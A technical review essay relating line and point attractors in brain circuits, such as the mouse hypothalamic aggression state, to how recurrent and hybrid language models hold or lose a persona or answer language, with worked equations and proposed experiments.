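Separate resting states would suit a disposition such as answer language. A continuous line of fixed points, which the theory uses for graded quantities, would suit sarcasm, since sarcasm comes in degrees.

The classic case is the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still. It receives brief commands for eye velocity, adds them up into an eye position, and keeps firing at the right level after the commands stop. Sebastian Seung's 1996 paper *How the brain keeps the eyes still* explained this with a line attractor. Neural activity tends to decay, and *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* describes how positive feedback within the circuit is thought to offset the decay. In its simplest form, with activity r, feedback strength w and input u:

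τ dr/dt = −r + wr + u

If w is exactly 1, the first two terms cancel. The activity then accumulates its input and holds the total indefinitely, which makes the circuit an integrator. If w is 0.99, the activity decays with a time constant (the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its value) of τ/(1 − w), or 100τ. If w is 1.01, the activity grows by itself. Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, call the last two cases leaky and unstable, and note that training with altered visual feedback can make the real circuit behave in either way.

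Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two neurons that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets replace negative numbers with zero. Every pair of non-negative activities that adds up to 1 is a fixed point. While both brackets are positive, the sum of the activities returns quickly to 1, but their difference stays the same. Suppose the circuit rests at (0.7, 0.3). If something adds 0.2 to both neurons, they return to (0.7, 0.3). If it adds 0.2 to the first neuron only, they settle at (0.8, 0.2). The circuit keeps only the part of a change that runs along the line of fixed points.

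A ring attractor is a line attractor whose ends join, so it is well suited to representing directions. In models of the fruit fly's sense of heading, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns.

### Recovery and slow fading

A memory can last a long time without being an attractor in this sense. Suppose a trace starts at 10, a disturbance immediately lowers it to 7, and it then loses 1% at each step. After a hundred steps it is at 2.6, 30% below the 3.7 it would have reached without the disturbance. A point attractor with a resting level of 10 would have returned to 10. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) also makes this distinction, using "persistence" for slow decay and "attractor" only for a state that a system has been shown to converge to.

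Line attractors recover only from pushes that lead off the line, so the direction of a test push matters. In a system with many dimensions, a random push is nearly perpendicular to any given line. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* therefore predicts that such a push will leave the stored value almost unchanged. In real line attractors, the stored value also gradually fades, because researchers usually find that activity decays very slowly in one direction and fast in many others.

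### A lasting aggressive state in mice

The closest biological parallel to a disposition may be a mouse's readiness to fight. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023) examines hypothalamic neurons that make male mice attack when artificially stimulated. The study used miniature-microscope recordings of these neurons in six freely moving males during encounters of about five minutes with other males. Surprisingly few of the neurons were active specifically during attacks.

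Nair and colleagues reduced each recording to seven or eight dimensions and fitted a model that switches between three or four sets of linear rules. Activity in one dimension decayed far more slowly than in the rest. They reported a time constant above 50 seconds in their summary and above 100 seconds in their main results. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity in this dimension averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attacks. It did not fall during the short pauses between attacks. When the experimenters removed the intruder, it decayed over tens of seconds.

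In some sessions, a second male arrived 30 to 60 seconds after the first had left. His arrival drove the activity away from the line, but it soon returned to almost the same point. This looks like recovery, although the second male may simply have provoked the mouse in the same way as the first. Nair and colleagues accept that only manipulating the neurons directly could settle whether they sustain the activity themselves or follow a signal from elsewhere.

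Two other results support the finding. The same analysis found no line attractor in a neighbouring region, the medial preoptic area, so the method does not find one in every recording. Across 14 mice, the time constant accounted for 77% of the variation in how much time the animals spent attacking.

Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* that the fitted model can create artificial oscillations at the boundaries between its linear rules and, as normally used, gives no measure of uncertainty about the dynamics. When they applied their smoother model to 104 neurons from one of the mice, they also found, with high probability, a region of very slow change where the line should be. This supports the shape of the line but does not show what causes it, and the two teams share several members.

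### Pushing the neurons directly

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, carried out the missing manipulation. Their equipment required each mouse's head to be held still, which prevented it from fighting, so the mice watched other mice fight instead. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same for watching as for fighting.

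After removing the other mice, the researchers used light to stimulate five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. In the eight mice tested, activity along the line rose with successive pulses and decayed slowly between them without returning to its starting level. The activity stopped accumulating after the third pulse, so the line is finite.

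They then stimulated five neurons from a faster dimension. The activity left the line during each pulse, then returned to roughly where it had been. When they first moved it along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position, not to the baseline. No intruder was present to restore the level, so this is much better evidence of a self-sustaining state than the return after a second intruder.

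However, stimulating the fast neurons had little effect on the slow ones, so the return may mainly show that the fast group's activity died down while the slow group's continued undisturbed. That is enough for an approximate line attractor, but in a Hopfield network the other neurons actively correct a disturbed one. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) applied a broader disturbance by briefly inhibiting the same region in freely behaving females. The activity returned to the nearest point on the line, wherever on the line it had been.

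The slowness seems to come partly from chemistry. In simulations by Vinograd and colleagues, networks whose connections acted over about 20 seconds could reproduce the measured time constants of about 50 to 200 seconds, but networks with ordinary fast connections could not. The integrator equation explains this difference, because reaching those time constants requires feedback to cancel 99.8% to 99.95% of the decay when τ = 0.1 seconds, but only 60% to 90% when τ = 20 seconds.

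Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this chemical explanation in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* by disabling these neurons' receptors for two slow-acting signals, oxytocin and vasopressin. The line attractor disappeared and the mice attacked less, although the neurons' overall activity fell only slightly. This connects the slow dynamics to behaviour, which Vinograd and colleagues could not do because stimulating five neurons did not visibly change how the mice behaved.

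An animal's condition can also change or eliminate the attractor. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* reports that in females the attractor forms only during the fertile part of the reproductive cycle. It also describes a later preprint in which moderately hungry males entered the attractor faster and left it more slowly, while starvation eliminated it. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech was involved in all these mouse studies, so replication by an unconnected group would considerably strengthen the evidence.

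According to *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, stimulating one set of neurons made female flies more aggressive for minutes, but those neurons did not stay active, so whatever sustained the aggression was elsewhere. The component that switches on a disposition may not be the one that maintains it.

### A line attractor in networks that read reviews

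In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found a similar structure in artificial networks. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including the widely used LSTM, to classify reviews as positive or negative. As a network processed a review, words like "amazing" moved its state one way along a line, words like "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

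To find the fixed points, they searched for states at which the network would almost stop changing if its input were zero. For a state h with N numbers, they measured the squared speed:

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

Starting from states the network had visited while reading, they adjusted h step by step to reduce q, just as training adjusts weights to reduce error. They accepted a state as an approximate fixed point if q fell below 10⁻⁸. For each architecture, this gave about 500 points close to a one-dimensional curve.

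A low speed does not show that a point is stable. For example, a network's state could be a single number h, updated by the rule F(h) = tanh(2h). At h = 0.5 the next value is 0.76, so q is about 0.07. At 0 and roughly ±0.96, q is zero. The point at 0 is unstable because the rule doubles small deviations from it at each step. The other two points are attractors because small deviations from them shrink to about a sixth of their size at each step.

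For larger networks, the matrix of partial derivatives at the fixed point (the Jacobian) takes the place of this single slope. Each eigenvalue λ of the matrix gives the factor by which a deviation in one direction changes per token, and so a time constant in tokens:

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

A λ of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 100 tokens, and a λ of 0.999 gives about 1,000. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant on the order of 1,000 tokens and the next two had time constants of about 100, while the average review had about 175 words. The slowest direction also ran along the curve of fixed points, as a line attractor requires.

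These networks mostly counted positive and negative words. The Yelp LSTM was 95.1% accurate, and a simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4%. A running total also differs from a persona, because every new opinion word is supposed to change the total, while a persona should survive words that don't fit it. Still, the study shows that ordinary training on text can produce an approximate line attractor without anyone designing it.

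### Why continuous attractors are fragile

A line of exact fixed points requires perfect balance. In the two-neuron circuit, suppose the strength of the inhibition falls from 1 to 0.99. The difference between the neurons then decays with a time constant of 100 instead of lasting forever, and only the midpoint of the line remains stable. If the strength rises to 1.01, the difference grows until one neuron falls silent, leaving two point attractors at the ends of the line.

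Almost any change to the parameters has this effect on ring attractors as well as line attractors. When Ságodi and colleagues slightly altered the connections in a six-neuron model of the fly's heading system, the continuous ring broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. Brains constantly change their connections, and training moves a network's weights in small noisy steps, so neither a brain nor a trained network is likely to reach the exact balance or stay there. If this objection is right, no real system contains a continuous attractor.

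Ságodi and colleagues reply that the line remains even though its fixed points disappear. In the altered two-neuron circuit, the sum of the activities still settles with a time constant of about 0.5, about 200 times faster than the difference decays. The state therefore returns quickly to near the old line and then moves slowly along it. They use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this holds generally. If the attractor is bounded, smooth enough and strongly attracting from the sides, a small enough change leaves a nearby curve or surface of the same shape, and the system still returns to it quickly and moves along it slowly.

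If the speed of this drift never exceeds v, the average error after time t is at most v·t. A heading that drifts by at most 0.001 radians per step is off by at most 0.26 radians, or 15 degrees, after 256 steps. After 10,000 steps the bound is larger than a full circle, so it no longer limits the error.

They also trained recurrent networks of 64 to 256 units to keep track of a direction. None of the solutions was a perfect continuous attractor, but all had a slow surface of the expected shape. The most common solution was a ring on which stable and unstable points alternated. Networks that performed equally well for the 256 steps of training could perform very differently after that. This was because the stored direction eventually drifted to the nearest stable point, and some networks had more stable points than others.

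Given this reply, continuous attractors still work as a description of behaviour over a limited time, which is probably all that a model of working memory needs. The time limit could matter in practice for language models, because two models that hold a tone equally well for a few hundred tokens might drift to quite different tones over 50,000.

### Lasting memory without a continuous attractor

Separate point attractors are one robust alternative, because a small change in the weights moves them slightly but does not destroy them. They can store only as many values as there are points, which is not a problem for a choice among a few dozen languages.

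In a 2023 paper, Park, Ságodi and Sokół proposed storing information in a system that never comes to rest. An input can shift the timing of a regular oscillation, and the shift lasts as long as the oscillation does. A small change in the system may alter the rhythm without ending it. Ságodi and colleagues note that reading the stored value may require a nonlinear step. A linear probe could therefore miss the memory, and a search for fixed points would miss it.

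A memory can also last for a limited time without feedback. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* describes a chain of stages, each passing its activity to the next, so an input survives for as many steps as there are stages. Only a memory that lasts indefinitely after the input ends requires feedback.

### Predictions for a language model

If a persona or an answer language is a point attractor, a small push to the model's internal state should wear off within some number of tokens, and a large enough push should move the model into a different disposition that continues after the push ends. The one-number network behaves this way. After a push from its resting value of 0.96 down to 0.3, its value climbs back through 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95. A push down to −0.3 sends it to −0.96, where it stays.

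Ordinary generation is a poor test of these predictions. If the KV cache still contains the instruction, attention can restore the persona after a push without a self-sustaining pattern. German sentences the model has already written can also prolong a switch to German when the internal state would otherwise have recovered.

A cleaner test would start from the recurrent state alone and give every run the same neutral text to read. Let S_F be the state after an instruction to answer in French and S_G the state after one to answer in German. Researchers could start the model from a blend of the two:

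S = (1 − α) S_F + α S_G

They would then compare the runs token by token and see where the blended run lies between the pure ones. The accounts predict different results for a blend that is 30% German, assuming that the boundary between the two basins lies further towards German than that:

| Account | Blended run | Gap between the French and German runs | Push unrelated to either language |
|---|---|---|---|
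| Point attractors | becomes fully French | remains | dies away |
| Line attractor | stays about 30% German | remains, or shrinks very slowly | dies away quickly |
| Fading trace | stays about 30% German | shrinks | shrinks about as fast as the gap |

Whether Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layers can produce the first two rows depends on their update rules. Evidence from transformers gives little reason to expect that these layers can. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* estimated how much of the change in a system's activity comes from its own previous state and how much from new input. Activity in the animal brain recordings was mostly self-driven, while activity in five transformer language models was mostly input-driven. Whether the models count as input-driven depends on how many dimensions the analysis uses for the input, and none of the five was a hybrid.

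The test has to measure the internal state, because the output can look like evidence of an attractor when there is none. If a model writes in either French or English, it could write perfect French for hundreds of tokens while its preference for French slowly fades, then switch abruptly to English. Small pushes would seem to have no effect and large ones would cause a sudden switch, even though the internal state had not returned to a resting state.

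## Whether a gated linear recurrence can hold a stable state

A recurrent layer of the kind found in hybrids can hold a disposition for a long time, but it cannot restore one on its own. The forget gate shrinks the state at every token, and neither Mamba-2 nor Gated DeltaNet has a rule that rebuilds a damaged entry from what is left of it. If a disposition recovers after a disturbance, something outside the layer must have contributed, most likely the text that the model writes and then reads back.

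### Half-lives

If a layer writes nothing new and its gate has the constant value α, the state after n tokens is αⁿ times its original size. Its half-life in tokens is:

n½ = ln 2 / (−ln α)

| Forget gate | Half-life (tokens) | Share left after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | practically none |
| 0.99 | 69 | practically none |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 61% |

To keep half of an instruction's trace through a conversation of 50,000 tokens, the gate would have to stay at about 0.999986.

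With a gate of exactly 1, nothing fades, but nothing recovers either. If noise lowers an entry from 5 to 4, it stays at 4. Gated DeltaNet can approach this case but never reach it, because of how it computes the gate. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (2026) gives the formula:

αₜ = exp(−A · softplus(W xₜ + b))

Here xₜ is the layer's input at the current token, A is a positive number, and W and b are learned weights. The softplus function is always positive, so the gate is always below 1.

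Mamba's step size controls both how quickly the old state decays and how strongly new input is written. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, points out that old information survives across a long text only if the step size stays close to zero. A Mamba layer that preserves its state this way takes in almost nothing new. It can also preserve or overwrite the wrong content when relevant and irrelevant tokens look alike. Gated DeltaNet is more flexible because its write strength is separate from its decay gate.

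### What erasure adds

Gated DeltaNet also loses information when it writes, but *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that only the fading affects the whole state. Content under the current key is multiplied by α(1 − β), where α is the fading factor and β is the write strength, while content under perpendicular keys is multiplied only by α.

Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, calculate how quickly an old value decays at the two extremes, with a gate of 0.99 and a write strength of 0.5. More than half of the value is gone after one token if every later token uses the same key, while its half-life is 69 tokens if every later key is perpendicular to the old one.

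Most content will fall between these extremes. For a rough estimate, suppose the keys point in random directions in a 128-dimensional space. Each write then removes, on average, a fraction (2β − β²)/128 of the state's squared size. With β at 0.5, erasure halves the size of the old content in about 236 tokens, even if the gate stays at 1. A disposition would last longest if it were stored under keys that later text seldom uses.

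### Lifetimes in trained models

Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, measured how long a disturbance lasts in the recurrent state of Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. They did this to find out whether rounding errors build up in the state. They recorded the layers' inputs while the model read long documents, then replayed five of the layers twice on the same inputs, changing the state by 1% at token 1,024 in one of the replays.

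| Layer | Average gate horizon (tokens) | Disturbance falls to 37% after | Disturbance falls to 10% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,970 | 550 | 2,937 |
| 14 | 1,895 | 164 | 2,233 |
| 30 | 4,156 | 281 | 2,270 |
| 46 | 8,342 | 80 | 2,239 |
| 62 | 61,659 | 1,382 | 2,693 |

The gate horizon, 1/(1 − α), is roughly how many tokens the gate alone would take to reduce the disturbance to 37% of its original size. In every layer, the disturbance fell to this level much sooner. Kozyrev and Maiboroda attribute the difference to erasure. The random-key estimate makes this plausible. By that estimate, erasure alone would reduce a disturbance to 37% in about 370 tokens at the average write strength they measured, 0.447.

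Averaging probably explains some of the difference too. The mean gate across the five layers was 0.862, which corresponds to a horizon of only about 7 tokens. A few gates very close to 1 can produce an average horizon in the tens of thousands while most of the state fades quickly.

The disturbance also faded more slowly over time. In layer 46 it fell to 37% after 80 tokens but took 2,239 tokens to reach 10%, compared with about 184 if the rate had stayed constant. Across the five layers, the median disturbance was still about a hundredth of its original size at the end of the 32,768-token window. Some of the state therefore lasts much longer than the 37% figures suggest, and a disposition stored there could outlast most of the other content.

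Lifetimes also vary widely in other recurrent models. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that the channels with long memories are concentrated in particular layers. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026) found that some heads in the early layers of Mamba-3, a successor to Mamba-2, have memory that lasts less than two tokens. Mamba-3 also has a minimum rate of decay, so no head can hold its state indefinitely.

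Training can also produce gates that retain too much. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) examined Mamba-2 models that break down on texts longer than those they were trained on. It attributes the failure to the models having states large enough for the training texts, so that they never had to learn to forget. Information that lasts a long time in the state therefore doesn't always mean the model has learned to preserve something useful.

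### Recovery and forgetting are one process

When a disturbance fades quickly in a linear layer, the layer is losing old information. The fading could look like the recovery that the attractor view predicts.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, derives how a change to a Gated DeltaNet state develops when all later inputs to the layer stay the same. Subtracting the original state from the changed one cancels every later write. The remaining difference D follows the rule:

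Dₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Dₜ₋₁

The same rule applies whether D is random noise or, for example, the difference between the states produced by instructions to write French and to write German. If the noise and the language difference are spread over the same parts of the state, the layer loses the choice of language as fast as it removes the noise. A Hopfield network, by contrast, can correct the noise and keep the pattern.

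A recurrent layer can lose noise and keep a disposition if the two occupy different directions in its state. Kimi Delta Attention has a gate for each channel, so noise in a fast-decaying channel could disappear while a slow-decaying channel holds a level of sarcasm. This would be an approximate line attractor. A disturbance along the slow channel would still change the level of sarcasm, and nothing in the layer would reverse that change.

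### Why one layer cannot have several separate resting states

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the update of such layers in a general form:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

Here hₜ is the state, and A and B may depend on the current input xₜ but not on the layer's own previous state. Merrill and colleagues write the second term as a matrix times xₜ. The layer can respond differently to "hello" and "goodbye", but for a given input it applies the same linear rule whatever its state contains.

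For a fixed input, a gated linear recurrence updates its state by a rule of the form h ↦ Ah + b, which cannot have exactly two resting states. If h₁ and h₂ both stay unchanged under the same input, subtracting one equation from the other gives A(h₁ − h₂) = h₁ − h₂. Every point on the straight line through h₁ and h₂ is then a resting state too, so the layer has no resting states, one, or infinitely many. The same is true of a repeated passage of text, because applying several such rules in a row gives another rule of the same form.

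For example, suppose a Gated DeltaNet layer reads the same token repeatedly, with a gate of 0.99 and a write strength of 0.5. The entry under that token's key settles at 0.99 times the value the token writes. It settles there whether it started with French, German or nothing, because the current token alone determines where it settles.

Stacking more recurrent layers does not create a feedback loop while the text stays the same. Information moves up the stack within each token, and a layer's state passes only to the same layer at the next token. A higher layer's gates can therefore depend on what a lower layer stores, but not the reverse. Once the lowest layer's state no longer differs between the French and German runs, the next layer gets the same inputs in both and begins to lose its own difference.

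In a hybrid, attention layers can store traces of the French-German difference in the KV cache while the difference is still strong, and those traces do not fade. If the difference persists through neutral text, it might therefore have moved from the recurrent state to the cache. An experiment that starts from the recurrent state alone could detect this by clearing the cache again partway through the neutral text.

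### Stability and state tracking

Several mathematical results describe what these recurrences can do, but none of them shows that a layer restores a lost disposition.

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that small disturbances in Mamba and Mamba-2 layers do not grow exponentially. Their measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby states separate:

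λ = lim (1/T) ln ‖J_T ⋯ J₂ J₁‖, as T grows

Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the state after token t with respect to the state before it. For a constant gate of 0.99, λ is ln 0.99, or about −0.01, so disturbances shrink. The proof guarantees only that λ is not positive, which is not enough to ensure that nearby states eventually converge, as Halloran and colleagues say they do. If the gate is exactly 1, λ is 0 and a disturbance stays the same size forever. For selective state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) gives conditions for a stronger property, input-to-state stability. Under this property, bounded inputs keep the state bounded and the influence of the starting state dies away, so an instruction held only in the starting state would be lost.

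Other results concern how a state can change. Suppose a user says, "Start in French, and change to the other language whenever I say 'switch'." The model must track whether the number of switches so far is odd or even, which is the parity problem. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that linear recurrent networks with limited numerical precision and a fixed number of layers cannot solve parity for inputs of every length if the eigenvalues of A are all real and non-negative. On a long run of identical inputs, the states of such a layer settle or grow steadily, until the network can no longer tell odd from even. In standard Gated DeltaNet, the eigenvalues are α and α(1 − β), neither of which is negative.

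Allowing an eigenvalue of −1 lets a linear recurrence track parity. The rule h′ = 1 − h takes a state of 0 to 1, then back to 0. In tests by Grazzi and colleagues, extending the eigenvalue range to negative values took recurrent models from random guessing to perfect scores on parity. However, the rule does not correct errors. If noise changes 0 to 0.1, the state alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 from then on.

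Merrill and colleagues show that neither transformers nor Mamba-style models with a fixed number of layers can solve some harder tracking problems, such as working out who holds which coin after any number of trades. The proof assumes a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Holding a fixed persona is much easier because nothing has to change, so these results provide little evidence about whether a recurrent state can do it.

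### How generated text can close the loop

These arguments about a single layer take its inputs as given. When a model generates text, its state influences the next token, which then becomes an input. The choice of token is nonlinear, so the whole system can have several stable patterns even though each recurrent layer on its own cannot.

A toy model shows how this could work. It doesn't describe any real network. Let s be the model's current style, from −1 for formal to +1 for pirate talk:

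s′ = a s + (1 − a) tanh(g s)

Here, a is the share of the old style that the memory keeps at each token. The term tanh(g s) is the style of the new text, and g sets how strongly the current style shows in that text. A resting point must satisfy s = tanh(g s). For positive g up to 1, the only solution is zero. For g = 2, the condition is the same as for the one-number network tanh(2h), so the stable points are also near +0.96 and −0.96.

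Suppose that a is 0.9, g is 2 and the model is talking like a pirate, with s at 0.96. If something pushes s down to 0.3, s climbs to 0.56 after 10 tokens and 0.76 after 20, and eventually returns to 0.96. Without the text's contribution, s would fall to 0.10 after 10 tokens and 0.04 after 20.

A weaker loop can make a style last longer, but the style still fades. When g is below 1 and s is small, each token multiplies s by about 1 − (1 − a)(1 − g). With a at 0.99, the pirate talk has a half-life of 69 tokens if the text contributes nothing and 693 tokens if g is 0.9.

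Attention could close the same loop by re-reading the model's own words. Suppose that an attention layer gives equal weight to all n tokens so far, and that m is their average style. After the model writes the next token, the average becomes:

m′ = (n/(n + 1)) m + (1/(n + 1)) tanh(g m)

This is the toy model again, with a = n/(n + 1), so it has the same resting points. A persona that persists, or even recovers, could therefore depend on either memory. But the average changes more slowly as the text gets longer. The value of a is 0.99 after 99 tokens and 0.9999 after 9,999, so recovery from a push would take longer later in the conversation. Real attention weights are uneven, which would blur this difference.

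Researchers could test the text loop by pushing the model's style, then either letting the model write freely or having it read neutral text of the same length before it writes again. If the persona recovers only when the model writes freely, the model's own text is helping to restore it. Clearing either the KV cache or the recurrent state after the push would show which memory the recovery depends on.

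### Loops and drift in real models

Mia and Amini's experiments provide some evidence of a loop in hybrids. They changed how fast the recurrent memory fades in three Qwen3.5 models by multiplying every head's decay rate by the same factor κ. This turns each gate α into α^κ and leaves the other weights unchanged. With κ = 0.5, a gate of 0.99 becomes 0.995 and its half-life doubles to 138 tokens.

Slower decay made the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, much more likely to get stuck repeating itself. The number of repetitive reasoning traces rose from 13 to 87 on 200 mathematics problems, and from 47 to 455 on 1,319 easier problems. Across the three models, reasoning on the 200 problems became 32% to 55% longer. Doubling the decay rate shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% and had little effect on repetition.

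A text loop would explain the repetition, because when the state keeps more of the model's recent output, that output has more influence on the next words. But the attention layers could also read the repeated text. The slower fading may also have damaged the small model, whose accuracy on the 200 problems fell from 66.5% to 25.0%, partly because some answers ran out of space. Mia and Amini suggest a useful control, which is to raise some heads' decay rates and lower others' at random. To test whether a repetitive loop is an attractor, researchers would also need to interrupt it and see whether the model returns to it. Getting stuck on a phrase is also quite different from keeping a persona while saying new things.

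A persona does not always hold through a long conversation. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of instructed chatbots talk to each other and found that Llama 2 70B drifted noticeably from its instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that attention to the original instructions weakens as the conversation grows. This drift is evidence against a strong attractor at the prompted persona, but the model could be moving towards another attractor, such as its default manner or its partner's.

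Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 used the word "attractor" to describe how free conversations between two copies of the model repeatedly turned to gratitude and spiritual themes. An attractor would produce similar endings from different openings, but the similarity might also arise because both copies had the same training and were reading each other's words.

Neither result is evidence about hybrids, since Llama 2 is a pure transformer and Anthropic has not published Claude's layer layout. Neither involved a temporary push to the model's activations. Kozyrev and Maiboroda did temporarily push a hybrid's activations, but they held the text fixed, which removed the feedback through generated text that could have restored a persona.

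## Whether recall and control divide cleanly between the layers

Afendulev and colleagues summarise their split-prefill and state-swap results by saying that attention recalls what the context said and recurrence controls how the model talks next. Studies of how hybrids retrieve facts support attention's role in recall, but they also show that recurrent layers take part, mostly by determining what attention looks up. Some of the recurrent layers' apparent control over behaviour could also come from directing these lookups, in which case a search for a persona or an answer language would have to include the attention layers.

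### Retrieval with the attention heads switched off

Michalak and Abreu (2025) make the boldest claim for a clean division in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among Paul Graham's essays, then tested whether three hybrids (RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6) could find it. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the sentence placed at ten different depths.

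While the models wrote their answers, Michalak and Abreu switched off attention heads, starting with the least focused. They measured focus by the entropy of a head's attention weights aₜ:

H = −Σₜ aₜ log₂ aₜ

A head's attention entropy is 0 bits when it puts all its weight on one token and 10 bits when it spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 tokens.

All three models scored zero on retrieval with every attention head off. Repeating the context and the question, which helps purely recurrent models, did not restore it. But Jamba needed only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer for near-perfect retrieval. This threshold is uncertain, since the paper also describes Jamba's accuracy as dropping to zero at six heads. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Jamba lost about 6 points with five heads per layer and about 42 with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, it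 lost less than 10 points with no attention heads.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but their experiment shows only that retrieval needs attention. The recurrent layers stayed on throughout, so the few remaining attention heads may have depended on them.

### Gather and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) explains what the important heads do. Suppose a prompt lists entries such as "scallops:84", one per line. A gather head collects the content of each line into the line's last token, the line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt compares these line breaks and reads from the one that matches the question.

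Purely recurrent models develop the same two steps, but they need more heads, and those heads are less sharply focused. In Zamba2-7B, the aggregate step happens in the attention layers. Bick and colleagues stopped nine selected attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the last position of the prompt, without changing any Mamba layer. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on tasks that mainly test knowledge stayed at about 70%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

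They also tried substituting layers. They trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate the layers of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, and assembled them into a model that scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Then they put Llama's layers back one by one. Most made little difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%, and a single attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Both removal and substitution therefore indicate that a few attention heads do the final lookup.

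In a later paper, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), the same researchers used this finding to build hybrids. They kept 10 of the 512 attention heads in a small Llama model, replaced the rest with recurrent heads and retrained it. The hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks, compared with 49% when they kept no attention heads. Keeping those 10 heads also let them shrink the recurrent state eightfold with limited loss.

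Much of a large recurrent state may therefore be compensating for missing retrieval. However, the benchmarks did not test persona or answer language. Testing whether the smaller state could still hold an instruction to write in German would show how much capacity such a disposition needs.

### Placement and training

*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* compares hybrids of 340 million parameters, trained from scratch with their attention layers in different places. Placement determined whether a hybrid could recall, but it hardly changed standard language-modelling scores. In the hybrids that could recall, the answer appeared abruptly at a particular layer. A small set of attention heads accounted for this sudden appearance, both in these models and in the larger OLMo-Hybrid 7B.

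Standard benchmarks can hide the same weakness in purely recurrent models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained such models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The models matched or beat transformers on common benchmarks but could not reliably find a birth year in a few statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens.

*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found a less complete division in eight-layer models whose attention covered only a limited window. The first attention layer did most of the recall. Long runs of recurrent layers then gradually made the answer easier to read from the model's activations, perhaps by bringing in entries from outside the window.

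Training affects the division too. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, asked Qwen3.5-4B questions about documents averaging 84,000 tokens. They blocked one of the two memories at the boundary between the document and the question, much as split-prefill does. The model answered 30.2% of the questions correctly with both memories, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with the recurrent state alone.

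The recurrent state seemed to matter more when the model could not copy the answer from the document. Attention alone kept 63% of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared there word for word, but 46% when it did not. It kept 60% when one piece of evidence was enough and 50% when the model had to combine several.

Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised the attention-only score to 25.0% and left the recurrent-only score at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added a second training objective, in which attention could not see the document:

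L = L_both + λ L_recurrent

Here L_both is the usual training loss, L_recurrent is the loss when the document can reach the answer only through the recurrent state, and λ weights the second term. Recurrent-only accuracy rose to 22.8%, and accuracy with both memories rose from 34.6% to 38.5%. Hybrids' usual reliance on attention for facts therefore seems to result partly from how developers train them.

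Some of the rise may have another cause, because recurrent-only accuracy also rose, to 11.3%, when Lee and colleagues instead added an objective that hid the document from the recurrent state. Testing the trained models with neither memory available would show how many questions they can answer by guessing.

### How recurrent layers build attention's query

An attention head finds the right entry by comparing its query with the stored keys, so the model must first build the right query. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that the recurrent layers do this.

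Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet, and Granite-4.0-H models, which use Mamba-2. Their prompts contain a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one key. They start the model's reply with "The value of mango is", so the next word should be the value.

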